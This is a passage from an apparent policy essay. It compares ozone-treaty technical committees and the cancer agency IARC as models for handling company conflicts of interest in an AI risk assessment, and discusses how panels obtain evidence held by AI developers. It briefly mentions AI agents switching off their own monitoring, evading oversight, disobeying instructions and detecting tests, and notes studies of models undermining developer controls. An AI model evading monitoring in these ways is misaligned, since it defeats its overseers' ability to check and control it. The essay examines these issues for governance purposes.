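Worldwide production of halons for fire protection ended only in 2010, and the phase-out remains incomplete in that aircraft still carry them. Commercial aviation may need halons for another 40 to 50 years, according to an estimate from a Montreal Protocol report cited in *The importance of continuing to carefully manage the world's existing halon resources*, by the Halon Alternatives Research Corporation (HARC), an industry coalition.

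### Methyl bromide

Farmers use methyl bromide to sterilize soil before planting. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 metric tons, almost 40% of the world total. Half of the US amount went to tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California. Governments brought the chemical under the treaty in 1992, and TEAP added a committee on it the following year. The committee soon had 65 members, including employees of the manufacturers.

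Unlike the CFC makers, these manufacturers had no substitute to sell. Jonathan Banks, then a co-chair of the committee, wrote that the industry "has no business interest in alternatives". American growers also feared losing sales to foreign competitors.

Gareau, drawing on Parson's book, reports that manufacturers and many users fought for the committee's 1994 report to conclude that no alternatives existed, then attacked the report when it came out. Accusations of bad faith were widespread while the committee worked. The panel's leaders told Parson that they had expected this kind of obstruction from CFC makers but never met it after those companies joined.

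The committee's conclusions were stronger than this history suggests. Gareau calls the 1994 report vague, but it said that viable alternatives were lacking for less than 10% of use, which implies that they existed for most of the rest. In 1995 most members thought that countries could halve production by 2001. Of the minority who disagreed, some thought countries could eliminate all of it and others only a few percent. If the committee had published only what every member accepted, it would have reported that a cut of a few percent was possible. By 1998 it was reporting that alternatives existed for 95% of uses and that no crop needed methyl bromide.

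Governments agreed in 1997 that industrialized countries would stop using methyl bromide by 2005, but they allowed exemptions for "critical uses". The test for an exemption was much looser than the one for CFCs, where a use had to be "critical for health, safety or the functioning of society". For methyl bromide, there had to be no technically and economically feasible alternative, and a government had to find that doing without the chemical would cause "significant market disruption", so a grower's loss of sales could count as a reason.

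In 2003 the committee reported that tomato and strawberry growers had workable alternatives for all their uses. The US government replied with studies of particular growing sites and an economic analysis that the California Strawberry Commission had helped fund. When other governments refused the US request at a meeting in Nairobi that November, the US delegate warned that refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition" in the United States that supported international cooperation. Governments then allowed the United States almost 10,000 metric tons for 2005.

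By 2009 the United States held more than 90% of all critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide. Its request for 2010 covered 15 crops or uses and equaled 15.7% of the 1991 baseline, according to the US government's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. UNEP's *MBTOC Interim CUN Recommendations* (2024) shows that the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee (MBTOC) was still judging governments' requests that year.

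The biggest retreat came after the committee had given its advice, when governments granted exemptions that the advice did not support. Gareau still partly blames the companies' presence, because it divided the committee and made its advice easier to dismiss. That is plausible, but a government willing to threaten the whole treaty for its strawberry growers might have ignored a united committee too.

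### Reforming the committee

TEAP first responded, in the mid-1990s, by recommending a smaller committee and asking that the evaluation of its experts consider whether they represented companies that market alternatives. By June 2004 the committee had 39 members. UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) lists the kinds of organization they came from, which include government research bodies, universities, nongovernmental organizations and fumigation businesses, but not chemical manufacturers. Members who had helped prepare a request for an exemption, or who had a financial or professional interest in the outcome, had to leave all discussions of that request.

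Governments reviewed the committee's methods that year and adopted new procedures, set out in UNEP's *Annex I*. Requests would go to subgroups of appointed members on a revised timetable. Governments had also wanted more members with first-hand experience of replacing methyl bromide, which would bring in people who knew that the alternatives worked, including some who sold them.

The 2004 review also raised the issue of funding. The treaty's trust fund covered travel for members from developing countries, but those from richer countries had to find their own money, normally from the governments, organizations or companies they worked for. This arrangement favors experts whose employers have a reason to send them. An AI assessment that paid travel costs and a modest fee could recruit more independent engineers.

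### The 2012 rules and one declaration

In 2012 governments adopted UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, which set new conflict-of-interest rules for TEAP and all its committees. The definition of a conflict is similar to the IPCC's, but it also covers interests that would appear to a reasonable person to impair a member's objectivity, even if they don't. It includes the interests of a member's partner and dependants.

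The panel's rules do not bar company employees, but members must declare their interests, as IPCC authors must. The declaration must name whoever pays for their participation. Members must renew it every year and report important changes within 30 days. They may withhold some information, such as trade secrets, but they must then say so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. An AI assessment could use the same rule to stop a developer's employee from swaying colleagues with confidential results.

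A member with a conflict may be recused from both the discussion and the decision, or from the decision alone. Either way, colleagues can still ask the member technical questions. A committee's co-chairs can recuse an ordinary member, but recusing a member of TEAP itself requires the agreement of three-fourths of the other members. On a panel of 20, that means 15 of 19, so five colleagues could prevent it.

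Daniel Verdonik, a co-chair of the fire suppression committee, is a vice president of Jensen Hughes, a consulting company that advises governments and businesses on halons and their alternatives. In a declaration signed on February 2, 2026, and published on UNEP's *Fire Suppression TOC Members* page, Verdonik lists shares in the company and work advising the US government on halon policy. According to the declaration, the US government and HARC fund Verdonik's participation, and HARC's recent contributors included the chemical company Chemours and the Alaskan businesses of BP and ConocoPhillips.

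These contributors do not all want the same advice. A company that sells halon replacements gains if customers switch quickly, whereas an oil company with halon systems installed may prefer to keep them. A reader who suspects that the committee has been too lenient about oil facilities would know from the declaration to look closely at that part of its report. The declaration omits the size of the contributions and whether Verdonik has ever had to leave a discussion.

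Another member of the committee runs a Shanghai company that makes fire-extinguishing gases, and declares shares in it and patents on manufacturing methods. TEAP's overall leaders are further from industry. UNEP's *TEAP Members* lists the three co-chairs in 2025 as an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency, an independent consultant and a professor of respiratory medicine.

### Would the model work for frontier AI?

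Five conditions helped company engineers give candid advice about CFCs and halons. Methyl bromide met only some of them, and frontier AI would too.

| Condition | CFCs and halons | Methyl bromide | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies can sell a substitute | Yes, for most uses | Not the manufacturers | For some safeguards, but not for the most capable models |
| Rival firms check one another | Yes | Weakly, since manufacturers and many users wanted the same answer | On some subjects |
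| The questions are technical | Yes | At first, but exemptions came to depend on market effects | Some are |
| A treaty already limits the product | Yes | Yes, with generous exemptions | No |
| A separate panel judges the danger | Yes | Yes | No |

The treaty and the separate science panel were in place for methyl bromide too, so they were not enough on their own. The clearest difference was that the manufacturers had nothing else to sell. One failure cannot prove that having something else to sell is the decisive condition, but organizers should check for it first.

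A developer with a good tool for monitoring AI agents could gain from a finding that agents need monitoring, much as a chemical company gained from a finding that users could replace CFCs. A finding that nobody can yet safely run models above a certain level of ability would put developers closer to the position of the methyl bromide makers, because it would threaten their main product and they would have no replacement ready.

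Frontier developers know enough about one another's work to catch weak claims. But Parson warns that participants stop sharing information when they think the panel's judgment could bring a particular firm large gains or losses. A finding that one developer's safeguards fail could send its customers to a rival on the same panel. The organizers of an AI assessment would also need to arrange antitrust protection, as the ozone panel's organizers did, before competitors could speak freely.

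TEAP's first engineers came mostly from companies that bought the chemicals. The closest equivalents in AI are the banks, hospitals and software companies that use AI agents and would suffer if those agents misbehaved. Their engineers have a strong interest in knowing which safeguards work, although a company that depends heavily on one model might defend it as stubbornly as the strawberry growers defended methyl bromide. An AI assessment could follow the ozone panel's order, recruiting from these companies first and considering developers' employees after the first report.

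The questions a panel is given matter as much as who sits on it. Engineers can test whether sprinklers protect a computer room, or whether a monitor detects an agent switching off its own logging. No such test can settle whether AI systems will escape human control within ten years. Company engineers have less to add on such a question, and their colleagues would find it harder to show that they were wrong.

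No treaty limits what frontier developers may build, but Parson argues that a credible threat of regulation can be enough to make companies cooperate. The US order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 shows that the threat is real. However, Parson also found that the ozone committees attracted little serious effort and wrote technically weak reports when participants believed they could block further controls, as some AI developers may well believe they can.

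The separate science panel would be the easiest condition to copy, since each of the two AI assessments now has a single team. Scientists without company ties could judge how dangerous the models are and whether existing safeguards work. A second committee that included company engineers could then advise on how quickly developers could adopt a safeguard, what it would cost and which products it would disrupt. An engineer there could exaggerate the cost of outside monitoring but could not remove the science panel's finding that agents need it.

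The separation would still be less complete than it was for ozone. Scientists could measure the ozone layer without DuPont's permission, but a panel judging the danger of AI would need evidence that only developers hold.

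## Barring company authors: the cancer agency

The ozone panel put company engineers on its committees, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) doesn't let anyone with a conflict of interest help reach its conclusions. Company scientists can watch its meetings and sometimes speak. IARC judged the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015 and the sweetener aspartame in 2023 more harshly than other official bodies did. These cases are weak evidence that panels without company ties are more candid, because the panels also differed in the questions they asked and, for glyphosate, in the studies they read.

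### How IARC classifies a substance

IARC convenes a new working group for each volume of the *Monographs*, which contain its classifications. The Preamble (IARC, 2019) sets out the current procedure.

About a year before a meeting, IARC announces the substances it will review and asks for data and experts. It finds most candidates by searching for people who have published on the subject. Candidates declare their jobs, consulting, research funding, paid work as expert witnesses and relevant public positions, and IARC decides what role each may have. Two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names and a summary of their interests so that outsiders can report anything missing.

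| Participant | Drafts text | Joins the discussion | Helps decide the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited specialist | Only on how people are exposed | Yes | No |
| Observer or health agency representative | No | When a chair allows it | No |
| IARC staff | When asked | Yes | Only to explain the rules |

Members must have no conflict of interest. Invited specialists have a conflict of interest but also have knowledge that the group needs. As an invited specialist, a pesticide company's chemist could describe how farmers spray a product and how much reaches their skin, but could not write about whether those farmers get cancer more often. Observers, who may come from companies, watch the meeting and must not try to influence it.

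The group generally reads only research that journals have published or accepted and final reports that anyone can obtain. A company that wants the group to consider an unpublished pesticide study can make it public through a regulator before a deadline. The study must contain enough detail for members to judge its quality and check whether the company reported only favorable results.

Members meet in Lyon for about eight days. They grade the evidence from studies of people, from studies of animals, and on mechanisms, such as whether the substance damages DNA. Someone with no connection to a study leads the discussion of it. The group then combines the grades under published criteria:

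- Group 1, carcinogenic: usually requires sufficient evidence in people.
- Group 2A, probably carcinogenic: generally requires two of the following: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence on mechanisms.
- Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic: generally requires one of those three.
- Group 3, not classifiable: covers most other cases, and does not mean that a substance is safe.

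"Limited" evidence in people means a causal link is credible, but chance, bias or confounding (some other difference between exposed and unexposed people) could explain the result.

The group seeks consensus, which the Preamble describes as broad agreement but "not necessarily unanimity", so one holdout can't block a classification. The chair may poll members when opinion is divided, but the poll isn't binding. The fixed categories also make it hard to soften a conclusion with qualifiers. If a substance met all three criteria for Group 2A, a member who wanted it in Group 2B would normally have to persuade colleagues to downgrade two of them.

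### Glyphosate

In March 2015 a working group of 17 experts classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans", according to IARC (2016). In a letter to three members of the US Congress, IARC (2018) said that the group had found limited evidence in people and strong evidence of genetic damage, and had also relied on animal research. The large Agricultural Health Study in Iowa and North Carolina had found no association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. The group decided that this result did not outweigh the associations in other studies.

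Two other bodies were more reassuring. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded in November 2015 that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard" (EFSA's *Glyphosate*). In May 2016 a meeting on pesticide residues run jointly by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) concluded that glyphosate in the diet was unlikely to pose a cancer risk.

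Critics soon questioned the industry ties of the two people who led the joint meeting. *UN/WHO Panel In Conflict Of Interest Row Over Glyphosate Cancer Risk* (Neslen, 2016) reported that the chair, Alan Boobis, was also vice-president of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a research group with industry funding. The co-chair, Angelo Moretto, sat on the board of a related ILSI institute. In 2012 the ILSI group accepted $500,000 from Monsanto, which sold glyphosate as Roundup, and $528,500 from the trade association CropLife International. The money went to the institute, but both chairs held their ILSI posts while they assessed glyphosate.

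Christopher Portier, a scientist who worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, attended IARC's 2015 meeting. Critics of IARC alleged that he was also under contract to law firms suing Monsanto. IARC said it knew of no such contract at the time of the meeting. It had admitted Portier only as an invited specialist, with no part in the classification, because of his job with the campaign group. It added that nobody at the meeting, including Monsanto's observer, had reported any undue influence.

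Outsiders could not examine EFSA's panel in the same way because, according to IARC's letter, EFSA did not disclose who its peer reviewers were or who attended its meetings.

The bodies also considered different evidence. EFSA and the joint meeting could use unpublished studies that companies had done for regulators, while IARC's group used only public ones. If the unpublished animal studies were sound and mostly found no cancer, leaving them out would make glyphosate look more dangerous than it is, but if they were flawed, including them would make it look safer than it is. Either way, the rules on evidence could lead the bodies to different conclusions even if the same experts had served on every panel.

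Another difference is that IARC assesses hazard (whether a substance can cause cancer at all), while the joint meeting assessed risk (how likely cancer is at the amounts people actually eat). Glyphosate could cause cancer in people who spray it for decades and still be harmless as a trace in bread. IARC (2018), in a briefing for its governing councils, notes that plutonium and processed meat are both in Group 1 because it assigns groups by the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger.

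This distinction does not explain the disagreement with EFSA, whose conclusion was also about hazard. In January 2016 EFSA's head nevertheless attributed the disagreement partly to the "screening aim" of IARC's scheme, as FoodNavigator's *EFSA defends its stance on glyphosate as the war of words continues* (2016) reported. The rest must be due to different studies, different judgments about the same studies, or the choice of experts. IARC also considered commercial weedkillers that mix glyphosate with other chemicals, whereas EFSA assessed glyphosate itself.

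### Aspartame

The aspartame reviews make a fairer comparison. IARC and the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) met within weeks of each other and announced their conclusions together on July 14, 2023. They had much of the same evidence because EFSA had already published many company studies collected through a 2011 request for data. IARC and JECFA's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* (2023) presents both groups' conclusions.

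| Subject | IARC | JECFA |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in people | Limited evidence, for liver cancer; chance, bias or confounding could explain it | No consistent link with any one type of cancer; chance, bias and confounding remained possible |
| Using sweetened drinks to estimate aspartame intake | A good proxy in the three liver cancer studies | A limitation of the studies |
| Cancer in animals | Limited evidence, because of doubts about the positive studies | No link established, partly because of doubts about the positive studies |
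| Overall | "Possibly carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2B) | "No convincing evidence" of harm from eating or drinking it |

JECFA kept its daily limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 2.8 grams for a person weighing 70 kilograms.

The panels read the evidence more similarly than their conclusions suggest. Both saw associations between aspartame and cancer in some human studies, and both said these might not be causal. IARC has a category for evidence of that kind, while JECFA had to decide whether to change a limit. They still disagreed on some of the science. JECFA gave weight to the fact that the gut breaks aspartame down completely into substances that common foods also release, so none of it enters the bloodstream intact. IARC's group found limited evidence of ways aspartame might promote cancer, such as oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells.

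*Did a Coca-Cola front group sway a WHO review of aspartame?*, by the campaign group US Right to Know, said that six of JECFA's 13 members, including the chair and vice-chair, had ties to ILSI. The Guardian's *Revealed* reported that the WHO had acknowledged ILSI ties for two of the 13 other experts who helped prepare the assessment. Coca-Cola, which uses aspartame in Diet Coke, belonged to ILSI until 2021.

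All six of the members' listed ties were former positions. A WHO spokesperson said that experts declare their interests for the previous four years and that these experts had last worked with ILSI more than ten years earlier, according to Just Drinks' *WHO defends aspartame panel allegedly linked to Coca-Cola affiliated group*. US Right to Know called the ties an obvious conflict of interest that made JECFA's conclusions "not credible". That goes too far, since a committee seat given up a decade ago offers no current gain. But it is fair to ask whether a panel is balanced when nearly half its members once worked with the same industry-funded group.

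### What the comparisons can show

In both cases the panel with reported ILSI ties reached the milder conclusion, as one would expect if the ties diluted it. However, IARC would probably have sounded more alarming even with the same experts on both panels, because it assesses only whether a substance can cause cancer. The aspartame panels were also not fully independent of each other, since three JECFA members observed the IARC meeting and IARC told JECFA its result in confidence.

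The comparisons also don't test what happens when companies' employees write an assessment. The critics found ties to an industry-funded institute, not Monsanto or Coca-Cola employees on the panels. Even a clear effect of such ties would be only weak evidence of how a developer's employee might affect an AI report.

The stronger conclusions may not have been the more accurate ones. In 2017 the Agricultural Health Study again found no association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, although it reported new data on a possible increase in leukemia. If glyphosate proves harmless, EFSA was right and IARC's conclusion was too strong.

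Some critics think IARC leans toward alarm. Of the 1,003 substances and exposures it had evaluated by January 2018, it put 120 in Group 1, 380 in Groups 2A and 2B, 502 in Group 3, and one in a category for things that probably do not cause cancer. IARC replied that it selects agents that are already under suspicion, which is a good answer. It also argued that its classifications must be conservative, because its revisions usually move agents to a higher group. This argument is weaker, because IARC tends to re-evaluate an agent when new evidence of cancer appears, so most revisions would go upward even if the original classifications had been right for the evidence at the time.

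A better test would be to give two teams the same studies, question and grading scale, but put company employees on only one team. The organizers of an AI report could try this on a single finding. If the teams graded the evidence differently, they would have to explain why, and readers could judge whether the employees had corrected an error or protected their employers. One trial would prove little, but repeating it in several reports could build up a record of results.

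### What exclusion cost IARC

Monsanto called the 2015 classification "junk science" and asked the WHO to retract it. The company set up its own expert panel through a consulting firm. The panel included many of Monsanto's past consultants, found no evidence that glyphosate causes cancer, and published its review in a sponsored journal issue.

IARC's scientists and funders came under pressure as well. Monsanto's lawyers, defending the company against cancer patients' lawsuits, subpoenaed working group members in the United States and their employers for drafts and emails. Members elsewhere received letters that IARC called intimidating. Lobbyists urged congressional committees to end IARC's funding from the US National Institutes of Health, and CropLife approached the governments of the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, which help govern IARC. *IARC Monographs Program and public health under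 siege by corporate interests* (2018), a commentary in a medical journal, described the intervention by members of Congress as part of a wider corporate campaign. The US funding continued until at least January 2018, when IARC's director thanked the institutes for their support.

Much of this would probably have happened even with Monsanto in the working group. The company faced hundreds of lawsuits, a decision on its European license and a cancer label in California. Its observer had access to all the drafts and later said publicly that the meeting had followed IARC's procedures. The makers of methyl bromide had seats on the ozone panel's committee and still attacked its report.

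Exclusion let industry argue that the process was unfair. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, complained in 2019 that IARC "relegates" experts from outside universities and research institutes to observer status. It also argued that bias and conflict of interest are not the same thing. But a manufacturer's employee usually has a conflict of interest, whatever they believe about the science. The complaint would be stronger if IARC excluded an industry scientist who had nothing to gain from the result.

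Keeping drafts secret also hurt IARC. The agency does so to protect members from interference and because early versions can mislead. But observers can read the drafts, so Monsanto could see what the public could not. Reuters obtained parts of the glyphosate draft from the company and reported in 2017 that IARC had "edited out" findings that glyphosate did not cause cancer. IARC answered that most of the changes concerned a review article co-authored by a Monsanto scientist. Members had decided that the article lacked the detail they needed to evaluate its claims independently. That is a sensible reason to cut the passages, but IARC gave it publicly only after the accusation. An AI panel could avoid this problem by publishing its reasons for major changes along with its report.

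Dealing with subpoenas takes time and money, and scientists who expect them may decline to serve. IARC relied on the UN system's legal immunities to protect its documents, but an AI assessment outside the UN might not have those immunities. Its organizers should arrange legal support for authors before publishing a finding that could be used in court.

Despite these drawbacks, barring company authors let IARC reach a conclusion that threatened a major product without any manufacturer taking part in the decision. IARC could also answer its critics by pointing to a published list of members, none of whom it had judged to have a conflict of interest. That defense is weaker if the public doubts the screening, as the dispute over Portier showed.

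### A ghostwritten review

A panel that bars company authors can still read papers that companies have written under other people's names. In 2000 a toxicology journal published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people. Monsanto emails that emerged in court in 2017 suggested that the company's employees had written it. In one email, an executive proposed producing another paper the same way, with outside scientists who "would just edit & sign their names so to speak".

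The journal retracted the review in a notice published online in November 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The editor, Martin van den Berg, objected that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the article without being credited as authors, and that it relied on the company's unpublished studies although others existed. According to the notice, as quoted by Nestle (2026), Monsanto may also have made undisclosed payments to the authors. By the time of the retraction, other papers had cited the review 614 times. Van den Berg said that the first people to complain to him directly were two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, in 2025.

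Bayer, which bought Monsanto, says the acknowledgments properly described Monsanto's role. In them, Williams, Kroes and Munro thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to exposure estimates and for discussions, but did not say that Monsanto employees had written any of the text. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) call for the journal to reverse the retraction. One of the signatories, Colin Berry, is a former Monsanto consultant.

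The editor's reasons for the retraction mainly concerned who wrote the review and which studies it used, so the retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. But regulators can no longer treat the review as an independent opinion. A spokesman for the US Environmental Protection Agency said the agency's new assessment of glyphosate would not rely on the review, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

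IARC's method offers some protection against articles like this one, because it can exclude reviews that contain no original data and have members examine the underlying studies. An AI report could likewise cite the original tests of a safeguard instead of a professor's favorable summary of them. It could still end up relying on original research that a company had secretly written or selectively reported.

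### Which of IARC's rules would suit AI?

IARC keeps people with conflicts of interest from writing or deciding its conclusions, and it mostly refuses evidence that the public can't see. An AI assessment could adopt the first rule and still use evidence that isn't public.

The UN AI Panel could adopt IARC's bar on company authors fairly easily. Under IARC's rules, the four technology company employees whom Oweke counted on the panel could probably serve only as invited specialists. They could describe how many agents their companies run, on what tasks and with what permissions, and answer questions about the tests. Other people would write the passage on whether agents escape monitoring and decide how confident to be in it. The panel would lose only the employees' votes and their drafting on that subject.

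Restricting an AI panel to public evidence would weaken it far more than barring company authors. IARC's aspartame group had about 1,300 studies, but the only good records of AI agents switching off their own monitoring may belong to the companies that run the agents. The panel would have to omit the hypothetical 6% finding unless the companies published their results, and they would be more likely to publish reassuring ones. Regulators can sometimes supply the missing evidence for chemicals, as EFSA did with aspartame, but most of the AI test data that governments receive is what developers choose to share. An AI panel should therefore let authors without conflicts of interest read unpublished company evidence, and should mark every finding that depends on it.

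The panel also needs to say whether a conclusion is about hazard or risk. Outside researchers can often test for a hazard, such as whether a publicly available agent can switch off its monitoring. Estimating the risk, which includes how often agents do this in everyday use, may require logs that only the companies have. A panel without company authors is therefore better placed to assess hazard than risk. If its report blurs the two, a developer could dismiss a sound finding about what agents can do by pointing out that they rarely do it.

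Rules on conflicts should cover critics of the companies as well as their employees. IARC restricted Portier because he had a job with a campaign group, and an AI panel should do the same to an expert witness for people suing a developer. IARC's members must avoid paid work related to the substances under review until the full volume is published. An AI panel could extend that period to a year after publication and cover work for developers, their investors and their opponents in court. Some good candidates would refuse, particularly those who might want a job at a developer, so the panel might have to pay its authors for accepting the restriction.

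## Getting evidence that only developers hold

An AI panel that keeps company employees off its author team still needs information from those companies. Unless it relies on public evidence alone, as IARC mostly does, it has to negotiate for access, and the terms will limit how candidly it can report.

### What outsiders can't see

Developers keep at least five kinds of evidence mostly to themselves:

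- Unreleased models: companies often use their newest models internally before anyone else can test them.
- Internal use: outsiders don't know how many AI agents a company runs, what those agents may do without permission, or how closely anyone watches them.
- Incident records: a company that catches an agent disobeying instructions can usually keep the episode quiet.
- Unpublished test results: someone reading about a reassuring test can't tell whether the company ran four others that went badly.
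- Training methods: a model may have memorized the answers to a public test, which is hard to rule out without seeing the training data.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. But outsiders can't judge whether either reason applies to a record they can't see.

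### Two claims in the UN panel's report

In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that without independent testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Tucker and colleagues criticized the Panel for relying on developers' evidence anyway and for not explaining how it corrected for this. Two of the Panel's claims depend on companies to very different degrees.

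The Panel reports that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can finish has been doubling every four to seven months. It credits its chart of this trend to the research group Epoch AI, which used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take to do it. In the chart, the doubling time falls from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have provided access to models and tokens (the units in which companies sell use of a model). The estimate of the doubling time therefore comes from outsiders who need the companies' cooperation for part of their work. Other researchers could check it by setting their own tasks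 for publicly available models.

The Panel also says that AI developers "are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code". It cites one reference and names no company. Only a company can count the code in its private files, so the figure must have come from the developers originally. It is unclear whether "generate" includes code that engineers later rewrote. A company that sells coding tools benefits from a high figure, so this may be a sales claim. The Panel uses it to support a warning that AI could speed up its own development and become harder to control.

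Tucker and colleagues used the doubling time as an example, but their criticism fits the code figure better. The Panel could have fixed most of the problem by naming the companies and saying that nobody outside them had checked the number.

### Seven routes to company evidence

An assessment team can get evidence from a company in several ways without making its employees authors.

| Route | Who chooses what to show | Who can withhold or delay it | Can others check it? |
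|---|---|---|---|
| Published model documentation | The company | The company | Partly, by repeating tests on released models |
| Written submissions | The panel asks the questions, and the company words the answers | The company | Rarely |
| Hearings | The hosts choose the questions, and the witness chooses the answers | The witness, unless a law compels an answer | Only against other records |
| Confidential access for a few named experts | The company, after negotiation | The company | Only the named experts |
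| Government testing bodies | The agency picks the tests, and the company usually picks the models | Both | Other agencies, if they get the same model |
| Legal powers | The regulator, within the limits of the law | The company by going to court, and the regulator by keeping its files secret | Courts and other regulators |
| Evaluators working inside companies | The company sets the limits, and the evaluators choose what to study within them | The company, through redactions and requests for delay | The evaluators, but seldom their readers |

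Published documentation is the easiest to use, but it can leave out doubts that the company has recorded privately. In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. The private version of its report put the central estimate just below two, but Anthropic also wrote in it that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic considered the estimate more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was a defensible best guess that omitted the uncertainty. METR read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said the models might already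 have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessment team with only the public report would probably have repeated the firmer claim.

Written submissions let a panel ask every company the same question, but companies can avoid giving comparable answers. In a July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers whether they keep records of what outside evaluators do with a model before release. Given the options "yes", "no" and "other", one company chose "other" and said it would ask the evaluators whether it could keep the records. Another offered to keep nothing on request, "if technically feasible". Submissions can also refer to documents that are already public. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an answer about OpenAI's models cites the company's own system card, which describes a model and its test results. A panel would learn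 more by asking for counts and the definitions behind them.

In a hearing, the questioner can follow up on a vague answer, and the public can watch. A scientific panel usually can't compel anyone to attend, but it can use testimony given to a legislature. On September 30, 2026, for example, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face breach and on wider patterns in the risks from AI agents. Painter could compare companies more freely than an executive of one of them could, but had no power to inspect their files.

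Confidential access has produced more detailed criticism. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. When METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even with this access, METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, for instance, to the sample size and wording of a survey Anthropic had relied on.

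Researchers with confidential access do have to keep information from their colleagues. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may know about unreleased models, which they discuss by codename. If the UN AI Panel adopted similar rules, most of its 40 members would have to approve findings without seeing the evidence. The panel could make this less risky by having two members without company ties read the material separately and write down their conclusions before comparing them.

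Government testing bodies can run the same tests on several companies' models, which makes the results easier to compare. OpenAI, for example, has worked with the US and UK institutes. But an agency that depends on voluntary access may hesitate to publish findings that could end that access. Government tests also don't show how AI agents behave in a company's everyday work, and the UN AI Panel warns that models may detect when they are being tested.

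Regulators with legal powers can seek evidence without relying on developers' goodwill. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). These powers may not cover everything a panel needs. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption protects companies' internal testing. If the Commission did obtain files, a panel would still need its consent to read them.

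### The terms for evaluators inside companies

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasized that the company can't veto their reports. It can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

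METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence a company can redact even without a veto over the conclusions. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though its staff would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers move faster.

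METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment. This requires a lot of trust, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its own six-week project:

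- OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access.
- OpenAI receives the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models.
- The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
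- Transluce takes no payment. It can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most to an international assessment, because outsiders have no other way to test those models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers said the program fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but still welcomed the program, since nobody had forced OpenAI to let anyone in.

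Apollo Research is studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's controls over them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo used this right in early December, when it said that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project and that this might prevent a definite finding (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)). If Apollo reports finding no evidence of a problem, readers will know that limited access could be the reason.

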